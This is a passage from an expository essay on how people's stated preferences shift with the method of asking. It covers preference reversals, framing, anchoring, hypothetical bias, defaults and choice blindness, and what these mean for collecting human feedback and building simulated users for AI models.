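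Suppose 80 out of 100 people prefer the safer bet and 20 prefer the long shot. They all choose the bet they prefer, but 40% of the time they put a higher price on the other one. Then 32 people choose the safer bet and price the long shot higher, while only 8 do the opposite. Reversals in the classic direction outnumber the others four to one, even though nobody's preference has changed.

In general, if p is the proportion who prefer the safer bet, and people misreport at rate r when choosing and s when pricing, the gap between the two kinds of reversal is

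(2p − 1)(s − r)

In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 percentage points. The gap vanishes if people are equally error-prone in both tasks, which is roughly what researchers assume when they treat any difference between choices and prices as a change of preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic allowed the two tasks to have different error rates, but they gave everyone the same two rates. O'Donoghue and colleagues let error rates vary from person to person, so stable preferences can explain a wider range of results.

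#### The forgiving test

O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which results stable preferences could produce under various assumptions about noise. Even their strictest test for group data requires only that the share of people who choose a bet and the share who price it higher fall on the same side of 50%. In the example above, 80% choose the safer bet and 56% price it higher, so noisy but stable preferences could have produced the result.

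They then applied this test to 323 earlier experiments, and to 424 from two recent projects in which the same people both chose between the options and priced them. In 72% of the older experiments and 80% of the newer ones, more people chose the safer option than priced it higher, which is the familiar pattern. But only 20% of the older experiments and 12% of the newer ones failed the test by more than chance could explain, so the rest are consistent with stable preferences.

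However, results can be consistent with stable preferences and still be weak evidence for them. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, students favoured the safer bet in 51.0% of choices but in only 11.6% of price comparisons. Those figures are on opposite sides of 50%, but 51.0% is so close to it that the pooled result wouldn't count as a failure. If preferences were stable, most students must have preferred the long shot, priced it accordingly and chosen almost at random. That is possible, but it fits badly with their reports of fairly strong preferences, and with the student who gave the same inconsistent answers three times.

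#### The demanding test

Matching each person's choices with the same person's prices allows a more powerful test. The two recent projects contained 84 groups of experiments, and each group had one pricing task and several related choices. O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that preferences and errors both follow a bell curve, then estimated the average value people put on an option when choosing and when pricing. In 65 of the 84 groups with one statistical method, and 69 with another (roughly 80%), they rejected the hypothesis that the two averages were equal.

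Neither the noise explanation nor the usual account of the effect's direction fits the better data. Choices implied more caution than prices in 54% of the groups by one method and 48% by the other. The direction depended on the kind of problem. When people compared a guaranteed amount with a lottery, they tended to be more cautious in choosing if the lottery had two outcomes and more cautious in pricing if it had three. Comparisons between two lotteries showed no overall tendency either way.

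However, a rejection might mean that the bell-curve assumption is wrong, not that preferences are unstable. The prices were lopsided, with a typical price $2.77 above the average. The two projects were also designed to study other things, so an experiment designed to test whether preferences are stable could give a different answer.

Still, these results suggest that a single adjustment won't correct for the method of asking. Using prices to measure people's taste for risk creates a bias that changes direction when a lottery gains a third outcome, so researchers would have to measure the bias again for each kind of question. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, also found systematic violations of procedure invariance when they combined estimates from 166 papers on risk.

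The findings don't support the most extreme version of the constructed view either. If people made up each answer from scratch, we could predict little about their prices from their choices. O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate a minimum correlation between the preferences behind the two, which ranges from 0.31 to 0.42 in the middle half of the groups. The true correlation could be higher, because noise hides part of the connection. People seem to bring something fairly stable to the question, and the method of asking then shifts their answer.

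### Making the reversal disappear

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, offer an explanation of the push in which people's preferences stay the same. They argue that some options are harder to compare with money than others, and that people who are unsure of a value drift towards the middle of the range they are considering.

They used bets like these:

- **Safer bet:** a 94% chance of $4.75
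- **Long shot:** a 19% chance of $23.50

The long shot and the safer bet both have an expected value of about $4.47. Someone pricing the long shot considers amounts from $0 to $23.50, and if they are unsure, their price drifts up toward the middle of that range, $11.75. The safer bet is easy to price because it is almost like cash, and any drift is down toward the middle of its range, about $2.38. As a result, even someone who prefers the safer bet puts a higher price on the long shot.

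If this is right, valuing bets in a different unit should change the result. Shubatt and Yang asked some of their 151 participants to value each bet as a chance of winning $24. A 19% chance of $23.50 is easy to value this way, because the answer must be slightly under 19%. A 94% chance of $4.75 is much harder to compare with a chance of $24, so this time the safer bet's value should drift upwards.

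The results followed the prediction. People favoured the safer bets when choosing, but valued the long shots more on average when pricing in dollars, which is the classic reversal. When they answered in chances of winning $24, they valued the safer bets more, in line with their choices. The same happened with delayed payments. People tended to choose a smaller amount soon over a larger one in about two years, but priced the later one higher in today's money. The average reversal disappeared when they gave their answers as a length of delay.

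This clever experiment doesn't establish that preferences are stable, because scale compatibility makes much the same prediction. Answering in probabilities should make people give the odds more weight and so favour the safer bet. People's reports of their own uncertainty are more distinctive evidence. They were 56% less certain about long shots than about safer bets when pricing in dollars, but 16% more certain when answering in probabilities. People who were less sure of their dollar prices also reversed about 16 percentage points more often, though with so few participants that gap could be due to chance.

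The new unit also made the long shot easier to value but the safer bet harder, so the distortion moved from one bet to the other. The average answer now agreed with the average choice, but partly because the error happened to bring them closer together. Agreement between two methods is therefore weak evidence that either one measures the underlying preference.

### Ratings and rankings of AI answers

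Developers of language models face the same problem when they collect feedback. They can ask people to score each answer separately, which is like pricing a bet, or to pick the better of two answers, which is like choosing between bets. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover compared ratings on a seven-point scale with rankings. The preferences implied by the two methods disagreed about 60% of the time, both for people and for a language model judge.

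Not all of these were strict reversals, because two answers often get the same score on a seven-point scale, and a direct comparison can then break the tie. But people also seemed to judge by different standards. They gave higher ratings to answers packed with information, but cared more about accuracy when comparing answers directly. The method even affected which training approach looked better, since a model trained on rankings beat one trained on ratings when evaluators compared answers, but not when they scored them.

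The models in that study are long out of date, but people's ratings and rankings in *PRISM-X* also often pointed to different favourites. A developer can therefore change what "users prefer" by asking for rankings instead of ratings.

The model playing a simulated user may also answer differently when it rates options than when it ranks them. If a company derives the instruction "be gentle" from simulated ratings, it should check whether the simulated applicants still prefer gentle comments when they see a blunt set next to them. If they don't, the instruction is partly a result of the rating scale.

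### What a simulator should aim at

If people construct their preferences when asked, they have no answer that is independent of the question. A simulator can only predict what people would say when asked in a particular way, so it should use the way of asking that matters for the decision. For an assistant that will give an applicant one set of comments, that might mean showing simulated applicants finished comments instead of asking them to rate "bluntness" in the abstract. Reflection doesn't remove this dependence, because someone has to decide what people reflect on and in what order, and those choices may also shape what people end up wanting.

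If people discover their preferences through experience, simulated users should imitate experienced people's answers rather than beginners' first ones. A developer would do better to base the simulated applicants on people who have been through several rounds of funding and know which comments helped.

If people's preferences are stable but their answers are noisy, the simulator should try to reproduce the preferences without the noise. O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend collecting both choices and valuations from the same people. This would help here too, because errors specific to one method can then show up as disagreements between the two.

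The noise view also changes what counts as a good score. Suppose a person with a settled preference between gentle and blunt comments reports it correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two of their answers will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

A simulator that always gave a person's settled preference would match any one of their answers 80% of the time. That is higher than the person's self-consistency, so on this view self-consistency isn't quite a ceiling. A simulator that also reproduced the person's error rate would match only 68% of the time, and would be wrong about what the person wants one time in five.

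## How much do wording, anchors and hypothetical stakes change an answer?

Suppose applicants say how blunt they want an assistant to be on a scale from 1 to 10, and each answer is typically off by 2 points in a random direction. The typical random error in an average of 100 answers is 2/√100, or 0.2 points. With 10,000 answers it is 0.02. But if the wording of the question also makes everyone answer 1 point too low, the average will be 1 point too low however many people take part. Since researchers can question thousands of simulated applicants at little expense, shared errors are a bigger concern than random ones.

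### One disease, two descriptions

A framing effect is a change of answer caused by describing the same options differently. In the best-known demonstration, from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it:

- **Certain programme:** 200 people will be saved.
- **Risky programme:** there is a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved and a two-thirds chance that no one will be.

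Other people read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. With the certain one, 400 people would die. With the risky one, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports that about 70% chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, but only 20% did when they read about deaths. The usual explanation is that people prefer a sure gain but will gamble to avoid a loss, and the description determines whether they think they are facing a gain or a loss.

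Each person saw only one description, so we can't tell who would have switched. But for the share to fall from 70% to 20%, at least half the group must have been willing to answer the same problem differently.

Later studies mostly find a smaller effect. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with 36 groups totalling 6,344 people, and Gaines puts the effect it found at 53–67% of the original size. David Mandel suggested that ambiguous wording caused the effect, since "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200. Joe and Leif of the Data Colada blog tested more precise wording in *Exactly* (2013) and still found the effect.

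Gaines's own attempt to reproduce the effect mostly failed. In autumn 2020, 1,000 Americans answered a version about relaxing COVID restrictions, and their answers differed by only about 5 percentage points between the two descriptions, a gap that could be due to chance. The new version used the phrase "200 of those 600 people", which may have made it easier to see that the descriptions were equivalent. Gaines also collected 11 other estimates from that year. Most were at least as large as Klein and colleagues' result, but all were smaller than the original effect.

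The effect isn't limited to diseases. McDonald (2021) combined 146 experiments on moral judgements, with 49,564 participants, and found an average effect of half a standard deviation. If answers follow a bell curve, that would move a typical person to about the 69th percentile of the group that read the other description. Journals appear to have favoured positive results, so the true effect may be smaller.

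#### Honest or harsh?

The closest parallel to an applicant's question about feedback is a 1941 American poll on free speech, whose result Klein and colleagues also replicated. In the poll, 62% of respondents said that the United States should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. The two answers mean the same thing, but "forbid" sounds harsher, and support was 16 percentage points lower with that wording.

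Answers to "Do you want honest criticism?" and "Do you want harsh criticism?" could easily differ by as much or more. Some of that difference would be legitimate, because harsh comments can be unfair and honest ones can be kind. To isolate the framing effect, a developer would have to show all the applicants the same finished comments, calling them "honest" for half and "harsh" for the rest.

Framing shifts people's answers in a common direction, so averaging doesn't remove its effect. A developer who asks 10,000 applicants about "harsh" criticism will get a precise estimate, but one that still reflects their response to the word "harsh". Mixing the two wordings doesn't solve this, since the result falls somewhere in between and depends on the proportions used. Framing also affects the annotators whose comparisons developers use to train language models. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*,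 cites work by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues in which simple changes to the wording or display shifted these annotators' preferences.

### A keyboard priced by social security number

An anchor is a number that people consider before they answer, and their answers tend to move toward it. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports an experiment on 55 business students. For each of six products, the students said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. The sales were real, and a random draw decided which of the two answers counted.

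| Product | Average price, lowest fifth of numbers | Average price, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Students with high numbers offered two to three and a half times as much as students with low ones. But over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than the trackball, whatever their number. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because the prices are arbitrary in level but orderly relative to each other.

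They think people try to keep their later answers consistent with their first. Suppose someone would have paid anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. If their number ends in 25, they have to decide whether the average wine is worth $25, and they may well say yes. The rare wine then has to be worth more than $25 to them. Their later prices fit together only because they remember the first answer and try to be consistent with it. An economist who saw only the later prices would think that this person had firm preferences.

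Whether anchoring shifts the average answer depends on which anchor each person gets. In the classroom, everyone had a different number, so the anchors spread people's answers out, but the average price for the keyboard, about $32, still looks sensible. If everyone had first considered paying $10, the average would probably have been lower.

#### How dependable is the effect?

Anchoring is among the more reliable findings in psychology. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results and puts the difference between high and low anchors at 0.825 standard deviations, which remains large after a correction for publication bias. But the effect is weaker or absent when people see a number without being asked to compare anything with it. It also seems less reliable for preferences than for factual estimates, such as the height of Mount Everest. In *The robustness of anchoring effects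 on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) describe earlier results on preferences as inconsistent, so the threefold differences in the business class are a poor guide to what a typical study would find.

Correcting for anchoring person by person is also hard. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates and couldn't reliably measure an individual's susceptibility. Groups may still differ on average. In *It's education, not gender*, Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2017) asked people what they would charge for a task, and the anchor had more influence on those with less education and work experience.

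Questions about an assistant can contain anchors without mentioning money. Klein and colleagues repeated a study in which people reported how much television they watched. One scale ended at "more than two and a half hours" a day, and the other began at roughly that amount. Fewer people reported watching more than two and a half hours on the first scale. Similarly, three criticisms per page might look like a lot if the options stop at "three or more", and quite mild if they go up to "more than ten".

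If applicants' preferences behave like the students' prices, their relative answers are more reliable than their absolute ones. An applicant may consistently want blunter comments on the budget than on the prose, even though the level of bluntness they want for each depends on the first example they saw. An instruction such as "be blunter about the budget than about the prose" would then be a more reliable guide to what they want than "be gentle".

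### What people say they would pay

Most surveys ask what people would do, without making them do it. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Saying yes in a survey commits people to nothing, so they can be generous, agreeable or optimistic about themselves.

Estimates of the size of hypothetical bias vary a lot. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, looked at 28 studies that used the same method for hypothetical and real payments. In the median case, people's stated value was 1.35 times what they paid. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 87 studies, puts the overstatement at about a factor of two, and *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 159 comparisons, reports an average of 3.2.

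These reviews cover different studies, but the choice of average also matters. If five studies found ratios of 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 and 10, the median would be 1.4 and the mean just over 3. A few very inflated answers, perhaps about saving an endangered species, can raise the mean enough to make ordinary people look much less reliable than they are.

Hypothetical bias mostly leads people to overstate what they would pay, so a larger sample doesn't remove it. Comparisons between options may be more reliable. If people double every price, they still rank something worth $10 to them above something worth $5. But people may exaggerate more for some options than for others. Suppose an applicant values gentle comments at $10 and blunt ones at $8. They state the first price accurately but double the second, because it is easy to say in a survey that you want blunt criticism. Their answers now show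 a $6 preference for blunt comments.

The bias could therefore work against the simulated answer in the running example. An applicant who fills in a survey in March may say, sincerely, that they want harsh criticism of their draft. In October, with the deadline the next morning, they realize that harsh criticism would mean losing a night's sleep, and ask for gentle comments. It's unclear which answer is closer to their reflective preference, because in October the applicant has something at stake but is also tired and frightened.

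Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, found that several changes to a survey reduce the bias. Researchers can warn people beforehand that respondents tend to overstate (known as cheap talk), tell them that their answers will influence a real decision, or ask afterwards how certain they are. Having people choose between complete alternatives instead of naming a price also helps. An assistant could make most of these changes with a sentence, such as "Your answer will decide how I comment on tonight's draft."

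### The option already selected

People also tend to keep the option already in place, whether that is the current state of affairs (status quo bias) or a pre-ticked box (default effect). Changing takes effort, a default can look like a recommendation, and people may feel that switching means giving something up.

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be an organ donor. People could change the default with a click. Only 42% chose to donate when the default was not to, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Jachimowicz and colleagues later combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, though it varied considerably between studies.

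An assistant can misjudge people's preferences if it infers them from their settings, because people may keep a default they wouldn't have chosen. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, Claude doesn't give extremely blunt feedback unless a user asks for it. Suppose 60 of 100 users would choose blunt feedback and 40 would choose gentle feedback if they had to pick, but half of each group never changes the default. If the default is gentle, 30 users get blunt feedback. If it is blunt, 80 do, because only 20 of the 40 who prefer gentle feedback switch.

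The same preferences produce 30% in one product and 80% in the other. Everyone who leaves the settings alone ends up with the same option, so a larger log of user behaviour has the same error. A simulated user fitted to that log would reproduce it. The remedy is to require some people to choose before they can continue, and to compare their choices with the log.

### The answer that sounds good

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. In 1993, Kirk Hadaway, Penny Long Marler and Mark Chaves checked American polls in which about 40% of people said they went to a religious service every week. Using head counts and other records, they estimated that actual attendance was about half that. Bad memory and the sort of people who answer polls may explain part of the difference.

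A different kind of social pressure affected answers in an American survey experiment that Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley described in 1950. They asked whether the United States should admit reporters from communist countries to send news back home. When this question came first, about 36% said yes. When it followed a question about whether communist countries should admit American reporters, 73% did. People found it awkward to refuse the other side the access they had just supported for their own. Klein and colleagues replicated this effect too, using North Korea in the American version.

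The earlier question may instead have reminded people of a principle they really held, in which case the second figure is closer to their reflective preference. We can't tell from a change of answer whether someone has thought harder or just wants to avoid looking unfair.

The admirable answer to "Do you want honest criticism?" is obviously yes, because few applicants like to think they can't take it. People are biased towards whatever answer they think others admire, and if they agree on what that is, averaging their answers won't remove the bias. If some applicants want to seem tough and others want to seem modest and undemanding, their errors partly cancel in the overall average but still mislead a developer who looks at either group alone. It may help to ask in private, or to ask what applicants did with the last comments they received.

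### Defending a choice one didn't make

Developers may not be able to solve these problems by asking people to explain their answers. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead.

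People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps immediately, and no more than 26% even counting what they said in an interview afterwards. They noticed swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. Many then explained the choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had. Their explanations were as confident and detailed as those for real choices. The researchers named this choice blindness.

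Wu repeated the experiment with AI replies. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs, and four times the next page showed the reply they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked a reply about how the planet Venus came to be associated with the Devil. When shown the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

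Wu's experiment shows that the reasons people write down are weak evidence of why they chose something, or even of what they chose. It doesn't show that 91% of human feedback on AI is wrong, because the participants had already clicked on the reply they preferred, and annotation companies don't secretly swap people's answers.

#### Blind or polite?

The people in these studies may have noticed more than they said. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. People reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick and asked people which choices had been swapped, the total rose to 92%. Pupils widen with surprise, and they also did so at swaps that people hadn't mentioned. Of the ten people who never objected at the time, nine said they had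 thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

The later answers could include some lucky guesses, but people rarely pointed to a choice that no one had swapped. Swaps were also easier to notice than in the original experiment, because there was no card trick, each picture stayed on screen for five seconds, and eight swaps gave people many chances to become suspicious. Only 10 of the 41 participants reported the first swap. In a second experiment with black-and-white faces, people never reported 26% of the swaps, even afterwards. People therefore seem to notice some swaps but say nothing out of politeness or indifference, and they probably do miss others.

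When a system misstates people's preferences, those who notice but politely say nothing cause much the same problem for someone collecting preferences as those who don't notice. If an assistant misreads an applicant and says, "You prefer gentle comments, so I'll keep it light," the applicant may not correct it. People's approval of a system's description of their preferences is therefore weak evidence that the description is accurate. For example, 96.7% of participants agreed with CLIPR's rules. The rules may well have been right, but participants might also have agreed with a slightly wrong version.

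Mistakes of this kind scatter individuals, because they turn each person's answer into its opposite. If 60% of applicants prefer gentle comments and the system records a random 10% of all answers backwards, the recorded share is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%

The majority shrinks slightly but remains a majority, while one applicant in ten gets the wrong comments. People can also come to hold a preference that was mistakenly attributed to them. Wu cites later experiments in which swapped choices influenced what people chose next, and reversed answers about politics changed how they intended to vote.

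### What makes these effects smaller?

The evidence is mixed on whether the effects of wording and anchors fade when people have experience, something to lose or a proper comparison in front of them. Economists often argue that they would, and that the effects are confined to the laboratory.

Ariely and colleagues tested whether experience weakens an anchor's influence by paying 132 students to listen to an unpleasant high-pitched noise. Everyone heard a sample first, so they knew what they were pricing. Students who first considered hearing it again for 10 cents went on to ask for 40 cents on average, while those who first considered 50 cents asked for 60. Each student set nine prices, and Ariely and colleagues found that the anchor's influence didn't decrease with experience. The computer also asked students to reconsider any price that conflicted with their answers about slightly higher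 and lower amounts. That kind of check makes a person's answers consistent with each other, but it can't detect an anchor that has shifted all of them.

Expertise and personal involvement don't reliably protect people from framing effects either. Kahneman recalled that Tversky got the same result from public-health officials as from everyone else. In Gaines's survey, the gap between framings was about 20 percentage points among people who knew someone who had died of COVID and 6 among those who didn't. The first group was small, so the difference could be due to chance, but the result doesn't suggest that people who take a question seriously are immune to its wording.

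Real stakes remove hypothetical bias by definition, but they did not stop the anchor from affecting the business students, who were bidding with their own money. Grether and Plott's students reversed their preferences more often when they played for cash. In Grassi and colleagues' experiment, telling some people that correct choices would improve their chances of winning a €50 voucher in a raffle did not clearly change how often they reported a swap.

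Putting options side by side can help when a feature is hard to judge alone. Ariely and colleagues describe a study in which one political candidate would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and another would bring 5,000 but had been convicted of drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately favoured the first. Those who saw both preferred the second, because they could tell that 1,000 jobs wasn't many.

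Blunt comments may have the same problem as the second candidate. An applicant who sees only the blunt set notices the tone immediately but can't tell whether six problems is a lot to find in a draft. The number is harder to ignore when the applicant also sees a gentle set that lists only two. Showing two descriptions of the same option is less dependable than showing two options together. Gaines gave some people a version that mentioned both lives saved and deaths, and they chose the programme with the certain outcome slightly more often than people who had read either description alone.

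## What do people say when they are shown their own inconsistencies?

People who see two descriptions of the same problem side by side may never notice that they would answer them differently. Reconsideration experiments make the conflict explicit by showing people two of their own conflicting choices on the same screen, then let them change one, both or neither.

Researchers count two answers as conflicting when together they break a rule. Most of these rules are axioms of expected utility theory, the standard economic account of consistent choice under risk. The experiments test whether people want to follow the rules once they see that they have broken them.

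### Planning a retirement in seven ways

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell University students to make imaginary investments for retirement. A student might choose at age 35 between a guaranteed $100,000 a year in retirement and a riskier plan that was equally likely to go well or badly. At 50, the student chose again between a sure amount and another gamble.

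Each student made 37 choices, because the researchers presented the same plans in seven ways. For example, one plan appeared both in stages and as final odds:

- **In stages:** a 50% chance of $150,000 a year, and a 50% chance of a second gamble that pays $108,000 or $52,000 with equal probability
- **As final odds:** a 50% chance of $150,000, a 25% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000

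A plan that gives a 50% chance half the time is the same as one that gives a 25% chance. But in one comparison between two plans, 25% of students chose the first plan when they saw the odds of both plans in stages, and 43% chose it when they saw the final odds.

The students then saw their conflicting choices together and were asked whether the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. They could pick one option for both situations, keep both answers or swap them. Some had also made choices that formed an intransitive cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. These students could rank the options or tick a box to decline. Students went through all this twice in a session, and 237 returned two to four weeks later to repeat the whole experiment, mostly with different sums of money.

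The students who returned revised 46.0% of the conflicting pairs and ranked the options in 72.9% of the cycles. This is how often they broke each rule, as a share of the times they could have:

| Rule in plain words | First answers | End of second session |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore outcomes that can no longer happen | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Choose the same in advance as on the spot | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| Make the same later choice whether or not you also made the earlier one | 13.9% | 14.2% |
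| Choose the same plan step by step as when comparing whole plans | 24.1% | 11.0% |
| Treat a plan like the gamble it amounts to, whenever the outcome becomes known | 22.1% | 8.1% |
| Treat a gamble in stages like its final odds | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| All six rules together | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Don't choose in a circle | 38.1% | 5.3% |

The third rule is the exception, as four rounds of reconsideration didn't make the conflict go away. One possible reason is that someone who has just turned down a guaranteed $100,000 feels differently about the next gamble from someone who faces it without having made that choice. Benjamin and colleagues tested whether giving up the sure amount makes people bolder, but about as many students became more cautious as became bolder.

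### Correcting a mistake or changing one's mind

The second batch of students also gave reasons for their revisions. In 45.7% of cases they said they had made a mistake, and in 38.4% they said answering all these questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both reasons as support for the rules. But the second reason would also be expected if people construct their preferences as they answer. So in more than a third of revisions, the new answer may not reflect what the student wanted at the start.

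If reconsidering helps people find a settled preference, they should reach the same answers each time they do it. The students' first answers matched across the two sessions 68.1% of the time, and their reconsidered answers matched 72.2% of the time. Random choices would match 49.2% of the time. Most students faced different sums in the second session, which could account for some of the disagreement. Among those who faced the same sums, 72.5% of first answers and 77.7% of reconsidered answers matched.

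This improvement is real but small compared with the fall in conflicts within a session. More than a fifth of the reconsidered answers still changed within a few weeks, even when the questions were identical. Reconsidering seems to have made students' answers more consistent with each other without making them much more stable. The 77.7% is a useful benchmark for anyone who wants a simulated user to predict reconsidered answers, because students repeated their own reconsidered answers only that often.

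### Pressure to please the experimenter

People may revise an answer because they think the researcher wants them to, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect. An applicant could feel the same pressure if an assistant said, "You want gentle comments, but last week you called kind comments useless."

As a placebo, Benjamin and colleagues also invited students to reconsider pairs of choices that already agreed. Students revised these only 1.9% of the time, so they weren't changing answers just because someone asked them to think again.

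The placebo doesn't measure the pressure to look consistent, however, because students whose choices already agree have no inconsistency to fix. When choices conflicted, the screen said that the student had picked one option in one question "but" the other option in another, which hints at an error. The options also kept the same letters across presentations, so students could guess which ones were supposed to match. The researchers acknowledge both problems and recommend replacing "but" with "and". They also suggest a tougher placebo that offers people the chance to change a reconsidered answer back.

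Few students admitted to choosing what the experimenters wanted, and those who did had more often kept their answers than revised them. This is only weak evidence that students weren't revising to please the experimenters, since someone eager to please might not admit it. The exception in the table is more reassuring, because students kept breaking the third rule despite similar pressure to follow it, so the pressure can't have been irresistible.

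### Choosing the rules first

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to use rules that the participants themselves accepted. They showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, a set of rules and asked which ones they would let determine their choices between bets. A rule that someone picked could then be used to select the bet they played for money.

On average, about 85% of participants picked each standard rule. About 10% picked its opposite, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". The opposites were included to catch people who would agree to anything.

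Participants then chose between bets themselves. Those who had picked a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't picked it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers showed people a rule they had picked next to the choices that broke it, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left both unchanged in 37%.

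Fatigue may explain some of that 37%. In a version where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Nielsen and Rehbeck left out placebo pairs because they feared tiring people.

The 47% also hides large differences between the rules:

| Rule | Violations where people changed their choices to fit |
|---|---|
| If you pick A over B once, pick it again | 79% |
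| If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 78% |
| If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 66% |
| If two bets share a possible prize, changing that prize in both shouldn't change your choice | 55% |
| Mixing two bets with the same third bet, in the same proportion, shouldn't change your choice | 34% |
| Pick the bet with the better chance of beating any given amount | 29% |

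The bottom rule was also the most popular, with 90% of participants picking it. Yet people left about half of their violations of it unchanged, perhaps because they couldn't see how it applied to the bets.

A follow-up with 500 people online tested both the rule about mixing bets and its opposite. People who had picked the sensible rule changed their choices to fit it in 31% of violations, and people who had picked the opposite rule changed theirs to fit that rule equally often. This gives more reason for caution, because some people apparently change their choices to fit whatever rule they have picked.

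Participants who scored below average on a test of reflection, which measures how well people resist quick but wrong answers, were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the sensible rule as to drop the rule. Those who scored above average did each about equally often. A revised answer is therefore not necessarily the more thoughtful one.

### Two rules out of six

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data from the original 110 participants. The first analysis had treated each conflict as a separate observation, so someone with many conflicts counted many times. Bayle and colleagues allowed for this and tested, for each rule separately, whether people revised their choices more often to fit the standard rule than to fit its opposite.

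The difference was clear for only two rules, the one against choosing in a circle and the one about picking A from a shorter list. For the other four, it could be due to chance, but that doesn't prove that people stand by their violations of those rules. For example, only about 5% of participants had picked the opposite of "pick it again", which left almost nobody to compare with. People revised 79% of their violations of "pick it again", so that rule may well belong with the first two.

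Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people, testing only the rule about the shorter list. On average, people revised 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite. This replicated the original finding, but people mostly kept the choices that broke the rule, even though it was one of the two best supported.

The new participants may not have been paying close attention. Of these participants, 78% picked the standard rule and 51% picked its opposite, so at least 29% must have picked both.

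Bayle and colleagues suspect that complexity explains much of the pattern. Circular choices are easy to notice, but it is much harder to see that two bets are mixtures of others. If they are right, some people kept their answers because they didn't understand the conflict, and an unrevised answer could be either a considered preference or a mistake the person still hasn't noticed.

### Breaking a rule on purpose

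Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, thought the earlier design made the rules look too good, because almost any rule seems sensible next to its opposite. They left out the opposites, called the rules "choice assistants", and let people revise all their relevant choices, whether or not they had picked the rule. They also presented the bets in a way that showed why someone might want to break a rule.

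Their participants, mostly students in Bonn, saw bets like these:

- **Bet A:** a 20% chance of €30 and a 42% chance of €9
- **Bet B:** a 20% chance of €30 and a 38% chance of €9

Bet A had slightly better odds. But a single random number determined what both bets paid, and for a fifth of the numbers Bet A paid nothing while Bet B paid €30. Someone who would hate to miss out that way has a reason to choose Bet B.

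Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and following it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. Participants were harder to classify, and more than half of the 237 in the main experiment didn't fit any clear category. Of the rest, 24% never broke a rule, 24% broke rules only by mistake and 52% broke them only intentionally.

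Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck arises because the two studies counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only by people who had picked the rule at the start. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their own data in the same way, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, including from 73% to 43% for the rule against choosing in a circle.

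Both ways of counting are reasonable. Counting only the people who picked a rule shows whether they follow it, but not how many people reject the rules outright. The wider count includes people who reject the rules, but a participant who rejected a rule at the start, broke it and then changed nothing is counted as breaking it on purpose, even if they were just tired.

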